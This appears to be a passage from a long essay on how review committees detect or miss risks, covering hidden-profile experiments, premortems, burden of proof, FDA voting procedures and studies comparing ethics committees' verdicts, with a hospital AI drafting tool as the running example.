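In other experiments, groups make the wrong choice because members never mention what they know, whereas at Lucent the dismissed defects did come up at the meeting. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose one of three candidates for student president. Candidate A was designed to be the best, with eight good points and four bad ones. Each of the other two had four good points and four bad ones, and the remaining facts about all three were neutral.

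In some groups, every member read all the facts, and 83% of these groups chose A. In others, the researchers divided the facts so that A looked worse than they really were:

1. Every member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones. Each member received a different two.
2. In one version, every member read all four of candidate B's good points but only one of the four bad ones, again a different one for each member.
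3. Each member therefore saw two good points and four bad ones for A, against four good points and one bad one for B.
4. The group then met to discuss the candidates. Between them, the members had all the facts they needed to see that A was better.

Only 18% of the groups with divided facts chose A. Psychologists call this division of facts a hidden profile because the best choice stays hidden until members combine what they know.

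The last section's formula explains part of this. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that everyone knows comes up 76% of the time in a group of four and 99% of the time in a group of twelve. A fact that only a pharmacist knows comes up 30% of the time in both, and in the larger group the pharmacist competes with more people for speaking time.

In an experiment by Stasser, Taylor and Hanna (1989), groups of three or six people discussed, on average, 46% of the facts that all members had and 18% of those that only one member had. The gap was wider in the groups of six.

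*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile, where some facts are known to only one member, were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that brought up more of these facts made better decisions. Group size affected the results, as did the amount of information and how easily members could demonstrate the correct answer. Whether groups met in person or by computer made no difference.

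Members may still choose badly even when they share everything they know. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave people a misleading selection of facts, let them form a preference and then showed them the rest. Many kept their first choice, partly because they judged new facts that supported it to be more important. A committee member who has already decided that the drafting tool is safe might likewise discount the pharmacist's warning. Collecting written judgements before the discussion could bring out private knowledge, but might also make members more attached to their first opinions.

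Another remedy is to tell the group who knows what. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995) gave groups of three a murder mystery in which each member had extra clues about one suspect. Groups discussed more of these clues when everyone knew which member was the expert on which suspect. Hospital committees have an advantage because some expertise, such as a pharmacist's, is obvious from job titles. Members are less likely to know that an administrator used to work as a medical interpreter.

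Hidden profiles are a particular problem for an any-objection rule. Suppose four reviewers of the drafting tool have all read the same favourable vendor summary, and each has also noticed a different minor fault: an outdated prescription, a missing warning, a reply in the wrong tone, or a slow response to an urgent message. None thinks a single minor fault justifies an objection, so the tool passes. If they had shared their findings, they might have concluded that nobody had tested the tool properly.

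### Effort in larger groups

People often try less hard when a group will share the credit or blame, which psychologists call social loafing. Karau and Williams (1993), in *Social Loafing*, combined 78 studies comparing people's effort when working alone and in a group. Effort was lower in groups by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, which means that about two-thirds of people working alone tried harder than the average person in a group.

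In the last section's example, a committee of twelve did worse than a panel of four only if each member's chance of noticing a flaw fell by nearly two-thirds. The average effect of loafing on effort is moderate, so it seems more likely to reduce the benefit of extra reviewers than to cancel it. This comparison is rough, because a drop in effort does not necessarily lower the chance of noticing a flaw by the same proportion, and most of the loafing studies did not compare groups of four and twelve.

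Loafing was weaker when others could evaluate each person's contribution and when the task seemed meaningful. This may explain why the Lucent experiment found no sign of it. Each reviewer filled in a form listing suspected defects and time spent reading, and reviewers on teams of four individually found as many defects as reviewers on teams of two. A hospital committee could copy this with little effort by asking each member to submit a list of concerns, or by making one named person responsible for testing the Spanish drafts.

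### Changing who is in the group

Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, kept group size constant and varied the membership. Mock juries of six considered the trial of a Black defendant accused of sexual assault. Some juries were all White, and others had four White and two Black members. The mixed juries discussed a wider range of information and deliberated for about 50 minutes on average, compared with about 38 for the all-White juries. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (2026) cites the experiment in its brief in the Florida case.

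The Black jurors' contributions explained only part of the difference. White jurors mentioned more facts and made fewer errors when they served on a mixed jury. They were also more lenient towards the defendant before the discussion, so they were not only responding to what their Black colleagues said. Perhaps they prepared more carefully because they expected others to challenge them.

Membership can also affect real verdicts. Anwar and colleagues, whose study Boyce cites, examined felony trials in Florida between 2000 and 2010. Juries drawn from all-White pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than White defendants. The gap disappeared when the pool included at least one Black person, even though that person often did not serve on the jury.

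These results suggest that a new member can improve a group even if someone else finds the flaw. A patient representative might make the physicians on a hospital committee read the drafts more carefully. But race was central to these trials, and a difference in profession may not have the same effect.

### Groups of language models

Hospitals and companies could also ask several AI models to review a system together. In *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 hidden-profile problems to test how well such groups share information. A single model with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. When the researchers divided the facts among a group of models that exchanged messages before answering, the group chose correctly 30.1% of the time.

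The models failed in much the same way as human groups. They settled early on the answer that the shared facts supported and rarely considered what the others might know but had not mentioned. Larger groups did worse, and models that reasoned better alone did not reliably form better groups. The models had no careers or friendships to protect, so embarrassment and office politics probably do not fully explain hidden-profile failures, though the models may have picked up human habits of discussion from their training text.

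The tests used models from 2025, and current models may share information better. Even so, five copies of one model have the same blind spots, so they are not five independent reviewers.

### Known answers and low stakes

Estimation and hidden-profile experiments use questions with known answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower or which candidate the designers made the best. Researchers can therefore measure errors precisely, but the task is easier than a deployment review. Participants in a hidden-profile experiment receive, between them, every fact they need and a short list of options. A hospital committee may need a fact that none of its members has, such as how the tool handles messages about chest pain, and someone has to think of running the test. We cannot learn from experiments with prepared facts whether twelve people are more likely than four to think of it.

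The participants also have little reason to prefer a wrong answer. Navajas and colleagues note that their questions gave people no reason to answer strategically, but a department head who wants an AI tool running by spring has one. Students in hidden-profile experiments fail to share information even when they all want the right answer, so committee members who want different things could well share even less.

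Real committees have some advantages over the groups in these experiments. Laboratory groups are usually strangers who meet once, for a minute or an hour, and cannot postpone the decision. Members of a standing committee can learn whose warnings tend to be right, ask the vendor for missing data and return to the question a month later.

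## How the wording and format of the question change the answer

The decision question can prompt a committee to run a test that nobody would otherwise have thought of. A hospital can put the question in at least five formats, and each one tends to draw attention away from something:

| Format | Question about the drafting tool | What reviewers may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no vote | Is the tool safe to release to all clinics? | Dangers that nobody has to name before voting, and conditions that would make the tool safer |
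| Checklist | Has someone tested its reading level, treatment instructions, warning symptoms and handling of urgent messages? | Anything the list leaves out, such as Spanish drafts |
| Open request | How could this tool harm a patient? | Dull or gradual harms, and how likely each harm is |
| Probability estimate | Of every 1,000 replies sent, how many will contain a dangerous error? | Harms that don't count as errors, and how little evidence supports the number |
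| Proof from the applicant | Has the department shown that fewer than one reply in 1,000 contains a dangerous error? | Risks the department never studied, and the cost of delaying a useful tool |

Nobody appears to have compared all five on the same proposal, but researchers have studied most of them separately.

The word "safe" makes the yes-or-no question ambiguous. One member may take it to mean that the tool makes fewer mistakes than a tired physician, and another that it never makes a serious one, so they could agree on every fact and still vote differently. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts to vote on drugs and medical devices, tries to prevent this. Its *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends questions with few qualifiers, no leading language and no double or triple negatives. Members should receive the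 questions in advance where possible, and the chair should settle what the questions mean before anyone votes. The chair can also propose a question the agency did not ask, after checking with its officials. These steps make a vote easier to interpret but do little to help members find risks.

### Lists with missing branches

People who work from a list of risks often fail to notice how much it leaves out. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978. They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, for a car that would not start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two groups saw versions with three of the named branches missing. All the students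 were told that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility, and they estimated what share of starting failures each branch caused.

Students who allowed for the missing branches would have moved the share belonging to them into "all other problems". They moved only a small part of it:

| Group and missing branches | "Other" in full diagram | "Other" in shortened diagram | "Other" if people had fully allowed for the gap |
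|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 8% | 14% | 47% |
| Students: battery, fuel system, engine | 8% | 23% | 61% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6% | 22% | 44% |

The mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for the students who saw the same shortened diagram. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople, but they did a little better than that description suggests. Only 29 mechanics took part, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

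In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. A vendor that lists fewer risks might therefore make its product look safer, even to reviewers who know the list is incomplete.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations. People may not think of the causes that a diagram omits, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust the person who drew the diagram to have included everything important. That trust would be fairly reasonable if an independent engineer drew the diagram, but less so if the company selling the tool did.

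The people in these experiments divided up percentages without being asked to look for omissions. A committee that asks what the vendor's list leaves out may do better, especially if its members write their own lists before reading the vendor's.

### Gaps in review guidance

Research ethics committees have incomplete lists too. In *Flying Blind*, Shum, Hey and colleagues (2024) searched the procedures, checklists and other review documents of 35 US non-profit research institutions for words related to the scientific quality of a trial. They report that 97% mentioned the risk of the intervention (though the count they give, 33 of 35, is 94%), 53% mentioned reducing bias and 10% mentioned controlling confounders, which are outside factors that can make a treatment look better or worse than it is. A pilot of the drafting tool could easily have a confounder. If the most enthusiastic clinicians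 volunteer first, good results may come partly from their enthusiasm.

The audit counted keywords and did not measure the quality of reviews. A document got credit for the word "risk" even if it gave no advice on judging risk. The keywords for reducing bias were "blind" and "open-label", so a document that explained bias in other words got no credit for it. A board with a good statistician may also not need a written reminder. Even so, Shum and colleagues reasonably complain that the guidance is thinnest on the technical points where members probably need it most.

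Pittelkow and Strech (2025), in *Resources to aid ethical review of clinical studies*, found a similar imbalance in 233 templates, guidelines and other aids in German and English. Seventy-six covered informing participants and obtaining their consent, one covered the risks of the intervention, and none specifically covered sample size, control groups, blinding or study outcomes. The gap may be smaller than these counts suggest, because another 23 covered study protocols in general, and some of those probably mention blinding. A hospital that based its AI checklist on these aids would have many questions about telling patients that a machine drafted the reply, but few about whether the pilot study produced sound evidence.

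### Imagining that the tool has already failed

An open request doesn't leave out any categories of failure, but reviewers may answer it with whatever comes to mind most easily. When Slovic and colleagues asked people how often various causes of death occurred, people overestimated dramatic causes and underestimated quiet ones. They judged homicide more common than death from diabetes, though diabetes killed about twice as many Americans. Reviewers of the drafting tool might likewise think of a fatal wrong dose long before they think of clinicians gradually reading the drafts less carefully.

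Changing the tense of the question may help. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, contrasts the usual request to say what might go wrong with a request to say what did go wrong. A hospital could tell its committee: "It is a year from now, and we have withdrawn the drafting tool because it seriously harmed a patient. What happened?" Collins, in *The premortem*, sets out the procedure:

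1. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly.
2. Each member writes down every reason they can think of, working alone and including reasons they might normally keep quiet out of politeness.
3. Members take turns reading out one reason each until the group has recorded them all.
4. The project manager uses the list to improve the plan.

Collins calls the academic literature on the method thin. The usual citation is an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), in which people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Klein's article describes this as a 30% improvement in correctly identifying reasons, but the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

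Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or its cons alone. Lower confidence can be useful when a committee is about to approve a tool with little scrutiny, but the exercise can also lower confidence in a good plan.

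Better evidence comes from an experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), which Collins also summarises. Its 101 participants were experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, either by brainstorming or by premortem. Expert judges then scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They also found more of the hard-to-predict risks that people had missed in the real project the exercise was based on. This comes close to counting the real problems each method catches, but the experiment used only one scenario, so we can't tell from it how well premortems work elsewhere.

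It is less clear that premortems help because people imagine the failure has already happened. In *Improving Planning* (Peabody, 2017), teams drawn from 52 Army cadets committed fewer fouls in timed field exercises when they used a premortem than when they used the standard military method. But a second experiment, with 72 people, found no significant difference between a premortem and simply asking for the worst case in the number of reasons or solutions people gave. Any question that makes people think hard about failure may be enough.

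Premortems can also point people towards the wrong causes. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi (2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants, who made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced participants' overconfidence, but they tended to blame imagined failures on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. A department that wants the drafting tool might blame an imagined disaster on a careless clinician and overlook its own decision to skip the Spanish tests. Outside reviewers have less reason to protect themselves, which is an argument for including them in the exercise.

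### Choosing between checklists and open questions

A checklist makes reviews more consistent, because every applicant faces the same questions and a tired committee can't forget one. Committees that rely on memory do miss things, and in recorded IRB meetings members often did not discuss required topics. The fault-tree experiment also partly supports checklists. Students who saw the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief attributed 39% of failures to them, while students who did not see those branches largely failed to account for them.

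Direct evidence that reviewers catch more risks with a checklist is harder to find. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Risk Identification*, Emmons et al. (2018) developed a checklist for aerospace projects, with instructions to consult data from past projects and to use several methods and perspectives. They evaluated it by surveying experts about its value. Experts can judge whether a checklist looks sensible, but their approval doesn't show that people who use it miss fewer risks.

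The case for open questions is that a checklist can contain only risks somebody has already thought of. San Diego was among the first to use a drafting tool, so it had few earlier users' mistakes to list. The torpedo experiment is the best evidence that a well-designed open question can bring out surprising risks. Stanford University relies on a similar idea when it asks researchers to write an ethics statement about their AI projects.

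Open-ended questions probably lead to more false alarms. Slovic and colleagues note that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more probable, regardless of the evidence. Their example is genetic engineering in the 1970s, when leading scientists publicly raised hypothetical dangers and soon regretted it because the scariest scenarios got the most publicity. If any objection can block approval, a vivid story could be enough to stop a harmless tool.

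A hospital can use both formats, and the fault-tree results suggest asking the open question first, before a list narrows what members think about. The committee can then go through the checklist to find what it missed. If someone raises a good risk that isn't on the list, the committee can add it for the next tool. This order is a guess based on experiments about cars, though, and a hospital could test it by planting a few known flaws in practice applications.

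### Asking for a number

A probability estimate can reveal disagreements that a vote hides. Two members may both vote yes even though one expects a dangerous error in every 1,000 replies and the other expects one in 100,000. But the estimates depend heavily on the question's wording.

Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fischhoff and MacGregor asked separate groups, in different ways, how deadly various conditions were. For heart attacks, the group that estimated deaths per 100,000 people affected gave an average answer of about 13,000. The group that estimated how many people survive for each one who dies gave answers equivalent to 131 deaths per 100,000. A third group was told how many people had died and estimated how many had survived, and its answers were equivalent to about 27,500 deaths per 100,000. The true figure was 16,250. A committee could guard against this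 effect by asking for the error rate in two ways and discussing any large difference.

People also tend to be too sure of their numbers. When they give a range that should have a 98% chance of containing the true value, the value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time. Experts can do just as badly. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed, and each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges did.

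### Who has to prove what

The same test result can lead to opposite decisions, depending on who has the burden of proof. Suppose testers read 300 of the drafting tool's replies and find no dangerous errors. If the true rate is one error in 1,000 replies, they had a 74% chance of seeing none (0.999^300). If critics have to prove that the tool is dangerous, the test gives them no evidence, so the hospital approves it. But if the department has to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 replies without an error, because 0.999^3,000 is about 5%. It has only 300, so the hospital refuses.

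This burden was central to the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would stiffen in the cold. Their evidence was incomplete, because hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a warm day. NASA managers challenged the advice, and four senior Thiokol managers reversed it over their engineers' objections. A seal failed the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

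Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the presidential commission investigating the accident that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove it was unsafe. With so little data on cold launches, they could not have proved either. Membership mattered too, because the people who knew most about the seals had no part in the final decision.

The right decision about the Challenger launch looks more obvious now than it did then. The essay *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. Of those who did not know what had happened, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to justify precautions. Of those who knew that a flood had occurred, 57% thought the city negligent, and an instruction to avoid hindsight bias made almost no difference. The essay also discusses Challenger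 and warns that hindsight makes people underestimate how much effective precautions require. A rule strict enough to stop that launch would presumably have stopped others because of warnings that were not followed by an accident.

Putting the burden of proof on the applicant can also cause long delays when the harm is rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one reply in 100,000 causes serious harm, a hospital would need about 300,000 replies without a case, which would take 15 years at 20,000 replies a year. The committee therefore has to say what rate it will accept and how much evidence it wants, or the demand for proof becomes a refusal. It could also approve the tool for a few clinics and collect the evidence there. Even a strict standard covers only the risks it lists, so a department could prove that the English drafts are excellent without testing any Spanish ones.

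### The order and secrecy of answers

The order in which members answer can matter as much as the wording. Until 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud, one after another, and explained their reasons as they voted. They then began voting simultaneously and explaining afterwards. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examines transcripts and minutes of 563 meetings held between 1999 and 2016. About 45% of votes were unanimous before the change, and 26% afterwards.

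One explanation is that members had been copying each other. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) estimates that about half of the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. They did so in only about 9% of sequential votes, because members who already agreed with the earlier votes could follow them without going against their own assessment.

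*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* attributes more of the effect to the discussion before the vote. After the voting method changed, members covered a wider range of topics, asked each other a larger share of the questions and divided the speaking time more equally. When the analysis accounts for the wider discussion, the voting method's direct effect on unanimity falls by more than half and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper proposes that members who can't hear their colleagues' votes before casting their own have to ask for their views beforehand. If so, a simple change in voting could bring out facts that only one member knows.

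The recommendations also seem to have improved. A smaller share of the drugs that committees recommended later left the market over safety or efficacy, or received the FDA's "boxed" warning for serious risks. The share of drugs they recommended rose slightly, so the improvement didn't come from committees becoming stricter. But this is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes around 2007 may have contributed. This measure also leaves out good drugs that committees rejected.

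The first people to speak can influence the result even when everyone votes at once. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* covers divided votes on an FDA panel for heart and circulatory devices between 1997 and 2005. Members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when the vote was simultaneous. Early speakers may have won over the others before the vote. If so, the chair of a hospital committee could speak last and rotate who goes first to limit their influence.

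Members can vote simultaneously and still vote publicly. The FDA considers secret ballots generally inappropriate for its committees because the public should know which expert holds which opinion. It records each member's name and vote. A nurse on a hospital committee might hesitate to vote openly against a department head. A secret ballot would protect the nurse, but colleagues could not ask the reason for the objection. The hospital could collect concerns anonymously before the meeting and still hold a named vote at the end.

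Written answers before a discussion also stop the first speaker from setting the agenda. The premortem includes this step, but researchers have not isolated its effect well. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) compared students who did a premortem alone with students who did one in groups, and found no significant difference in how confident they were in the plan afterwards. The study had only 43 students and published no count of the risks they found, so it gives little evidence about which approach finds more risks. An earlier meta-analysis that it cites found that groups brainstorming together produce fewer unique ideas than people working alone, which favours writing first.

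Members are probably less likely to stick to their first opinions if they write a list of concerns instead of a verdict. A member who has written "nobody has tested the Spanish drafts" has no verdict to defend, and can cross out the concern if someone shows that they were tested.

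## Tests that sent the same or a fake proposal to different committees

A proposal normally goes to one committee, so nobody learns whether a different committee would have found other faults in it. Some researchers have submitted proposals with planted faults so that they could count how many the committees missed. Others have sent one genuine proposal to several committees. If only one committee raises a danger, either it raised a false alarm or the others missed something, but the comparison alone can't show which.

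### A surgical device that did not exist

In 2008 and early 2009, undercover investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) posed as a medical device company that had a mailbox but no offices. Their invented device, meant to help women heal after surgery, matched several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. Kutz told Congress that the investigators kept parts of the study plan vague, forged a CV and a medical licence for a fictitious researcher, and sent everything to three private IRBs.

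One of the three approved the study by seven votes to none. American Medical News (2009) identified it as Coast Independent Review Board, a company in Colorado. The investigators had falsely told Coast that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. Nobody at Coast checked the FDA's online database, which had no record of any clearance. According to the minutes, the members took the claim as a reason to skip a risk assessment and thought the device "probably very safe". They asked for a consent form that a fifth-grader could read, but never asked to see the animal studies that the application mentioned.

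The other two boards asked much harder questions. One asked for the results of the animal studies, and its manager later said the device might cause infection or even sepsis. The other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record the incisions. One of its members, who had reviewed research there for 15 years, called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The board rejected it unanimously. The investigators lacked the expertise to answer these questions, so they withdrew both applications.

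The published evidence doesn't show whether board size explains the difference, because Kutz gives the number of voters only for Coast, where there were seven. All seven accepted a claim that any of them could have checked. If each had independently had a 30% chance of checking it, the chance that at least one would have was 92%. More likely, they all trusted the paperwork, or each assumed that a colleague had checked. A hospital's AI committee could easily make the same mistake with a vendor's claim of regulatory clearance.

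The investigators chose these three IRBs because they required less initial paperwork than others. More demanding boards might have done better, so the test does not show that a third of IRBs would approve a dangerous device. Coast stopped considering new studies for 30 days while it reviewed its procedures.

Consulting two more boards exposed the missing safety evidence, but none of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence. Representatives of one board that rejected the study said the company had looked credible because of its federal "assurance", a formal promise to follow research rules. The GAO had obtained the assurance online and by fax, naming an ethics board that it had also invented.

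In an older experiment with many more boards, Goldman and Katz (1982) sent three deliberately flawed research plans to 32 university IRBs, of which 22 took part. Each plan had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. According to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, a substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs. The boards were fairly consistent in objecting to the consent forms, but not in identifying what was wrong with them.

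The chair of one participating board replied that judging scientific design was not an IRB's job. If other boards agreed, some of the misses happened because boards did not think they had to check the design. A hospital committee could likewise miss a badly designed pilot study if its members assumed that somebody else had checked the statistics.

### The same proposal, different verdicts

Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, used real proposals, because planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. They recruited 50 randomly selected animal research committees in the United States, and each supplied three proposals for animal behaviour studies that it had recently reviewed. The researchers removed the names of people and universities, and another committee then reviewed each proposal. Across the 150 proposals, the new decisions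 were statistically unrelated to the original ones.

Most of these committees were probably quite large. The project's grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, lists about 500 members across the 50 committees, or roughly ten each. Their size evidently did not make their decisions predictable.

In a later lecture, Herzog said that the new committee reached a different decision 79% of the time. Few of these differences could have been new rejections, because the new committees rejected only 17 studies. Many were probably about whether to approve a study as written or ask for changes. The original committees had approved 16 of the 17 rejected studies. In each of those 16 cases, the original committee may have wrongly approved the study, or the new one may have wrongly rejected it. If the original committees approved about 94% of all the studies they saw, they would have approved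 about 16 of any 17 by chance alone.

With the names removed, the new committees also could not draw on what the original committee knew about the laboratory and its staff. Reviewers judged 61% of the applications hard to understand, badly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals, and people often disagree when they have to guess what a researcher means.

Committees agreed more often in a smaller English study. In *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee Decision-Making*, Angell, Sutton and colleagues had three research ethics committees review the same 18 applications in 2004 and 2005. For each application, one committee's decision counted, and the other two reviewed an unlabelled copy among their ordinary work. All three reached the same decision on 11 applications. The kappa statistic, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.29. With so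 few applications, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from just below 0 to 0.73.

The number of applications refused depends on how the committees' decisions are combined. Acting alone, the three committees would have refused two, two and five of the 18 applications. Six would have failed if one committee's refusal were enough to stop an application, but only two if two committees had to refuse. Nobody knows how many of the six deserved to fail, so the stricter rule might have prevented four misses or caused four false alarms.

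A unanimous vote does not reliably predict what another committee would decide. One teaching hospital's IRB decided unanimously in 97% of cases, according to the National Academies' description of a 1984 study by Chlebowski. In the GAO test, Coast unanimously approved a device that another board unanimously rejected.

### Different lists of concerns

The English committees usually asked for changes or more information, but two committees that both did so may have wanted quite different things. England's Health Research Authority, which coordinates 67 research ethics committees of up to 18 members each, sometimes sends one application to many of them to compare their reviews. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed the minutes from two of these exercises.

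In one test, 15 committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. Between them they raised 130 different topics, but no committee raised more than 37, and two raised only nine. Only eight topics came up at more than half of the committees.

Trace and Kolstoe counted any topic a committee discussed, even favourably, so the 130 topics were not all risks. Of these, 48 concerned the wording of information sheets and consent forms. Some of the others were serious, though. Ten committees discussed whether a patient's infection might get worse or whether the researchers would detect side effects, while five did not. The application addressed these points, so some of the five may have read it and been satisfied. The committees also knew this was an exercise and could not question the researchers as they normally would.

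Committees were much more consistent about an obvious physical danger. In the other exercise, 20 committees reviewed a study of boxes for newborns to sleep in beside their parents, and 19 commented on how parents would use the box. A second committee is probably most useful for less obvious problems.

One study came close to comparing large and small reviews of the same proposal. Deeds, Castillo and colleagues (2008), in *An HIV Prevention Protocol Reviewed at 15 National Sites*, collected ethics committees' responses to a study of young people at risk of HIV. At 11 sites the full board reviewed the proposal. At the other four, the chair or designated members reviewed it alone, in an expedited review. Committees at 13 sites raised 82 concerns, an average of 6.3 each, and the other two raised nothing substantial.

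Deeds and colleagues do not separate the concerns by type of review, so their results can't show whether full boards raised more concerns or different ones. Even a breakdown would be hard to interpret, because the committees chose the type of review themselves, and a committee that was already worried would have had more reason to involve the full board.

Both kinds of review may have neglected effects on communities. The study mapped high-risk neighbourhoods and recruited young people in places such as parks and clubs, but only 17% of the concerns were about these effects. One committee did require notice to community leaders, and another wanted letters of permission from the places where recruitment would happen. *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007) found that community considerations were also among the least common topics in the English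 committees' letters about the 18 applications, while informed consent was the most common. A hospital committee with similar habits might ask whether each patient knows about the drafting tool, but not whether Spanish-speaking patients as a group get worse replies.

Some differences between sites had causes other than care or skill. For example, 14 of the 15 sites could recruit teenagers without their parents' permission, but one could not because of how it interpreted state law.

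### Disagreements about values

Committees can also notice the same feature of a proposal and disagree about whether it is acceptable. For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and colleagues (2016) submitted a trial involving premature babies to 12 English committees whose members did not know that it was a test. The trial would enrol babies unless their parents opted out. Trace and Kolstoe, who also analysed the committees' minutes, found that all 12 discussed this approach to consent. After corresponding with the researchers, nine committees approved the trial. The three that refused it all considered opt-out consent ethically invalid.

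None of the 12 committees had overlooked the issue, so a thirteenth would have added only another opinion. Angell and colleagues likewise separate differences in moral judgement, which may be unavoidable or even desirable, from carelessness and conflicts of interest, which administrators should try to reduce. Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues (1993), in *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards*, ask whether to expect consistent standards in a field that is changing quickly, as AIDS research was at the time. Hospital AI is also changing quickly, and two sensible committees could easily disagree about whether to tell patients that a machine drafted the reply they received.

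This defence does not help Coast, because whether the FDA had cleared the device was a matter of fact. It also covers only some of the disagreement about animal research. Varga notes in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* (2013) that members in Plous and Herzog's study disagreed on everything except expected pain, the one question for which they had detailed criteria. In an earlier test by Dresser, 32 committees generally agreed that four invented studies needed changes to reduce harm to the animals, but agreed less about whether the research justified using animals at all.

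Clear definitions may therefore remove some disagreements that look like differences in values, but they don't always work. Herzog once asked three members of his own committee which federal pain category suited a study that took blood from sparrows, and got three different answers. Still, a hospital would probably get more consistent reviews of a drafting tool if it defined "dangerous error" before asking anyone to estimate how common such errors were.

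### How many reviewers a stable score needs

Grant reviewers give numerical scores, so their disagreement is easier to measure. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the US National Institutes of Health's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on the assigned reviewer than on the proposed research.

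The task was unusually hard, because the NIH had eventually funded all the applications, so none was likely to be terrible. Reviewers find it easier to agree on weak work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the best ones. Deployment reviewers look for serious faults, so they may agree more often than Pier's reviewers did.

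Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, give a way to work out how many reviewers a stable score needs. Let r be the reliability of one reviewer's score, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications. The reliability of the average of k independent scores is then:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In earlier studies, r ranged from 0.17 to 0.37, so a panel would need between 6 and 15 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.75, a common standard for "good". At one Norwegian funder, r was 0.29, which gives a reliability of 0.62 with 4 reviewers and 0.83 with 12.

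This is a good argument for having a large group judge a proposal's overall merit, provided that its members score independently, but a weaker one for having the group look for flaws. If eleven reviewers give a tool six out of seven and the twelfth gives it one after finding a wrong prescription, the average is still about 5.6. A perfectly reliable score can also be wrong. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that very high agreement may mean reviewers are too alike to catch what the others miss.

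Hesselberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Only about 3% of the disagreement came from reviewers who were consistently harsher or more lenient. Most of it either depended on the particular application or remained unexplained. Removing the harshest reviewers would therefore do little to reduce disagreement. Clearer criteria would probably help somewhat more, though Hesselberg and colleagues expect only small improvements.

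Discussion does not reliably solve the problem either. Pier et al. (2017) found that discussion in grant panels widened the differences between panels' scores, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. In contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that European Union grant reviewers, who nearly always worked in threes, showed high agreement both before and after they met. However, it also cites studies of larger panels in which discussion brought members closer to agreement without making the final score more reliable.

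### One large committee or two small panels

Dividing a hospital committee of ten into two panels of five that never meet helps catch more flaws only if it changes how the reviewers form or combine their opinions. It might help if talking makes the members of a group more alike. But when reviewers work independently and one objection is enough, ten of them are equally likely to miss a flaw whether they sit in one room or two.

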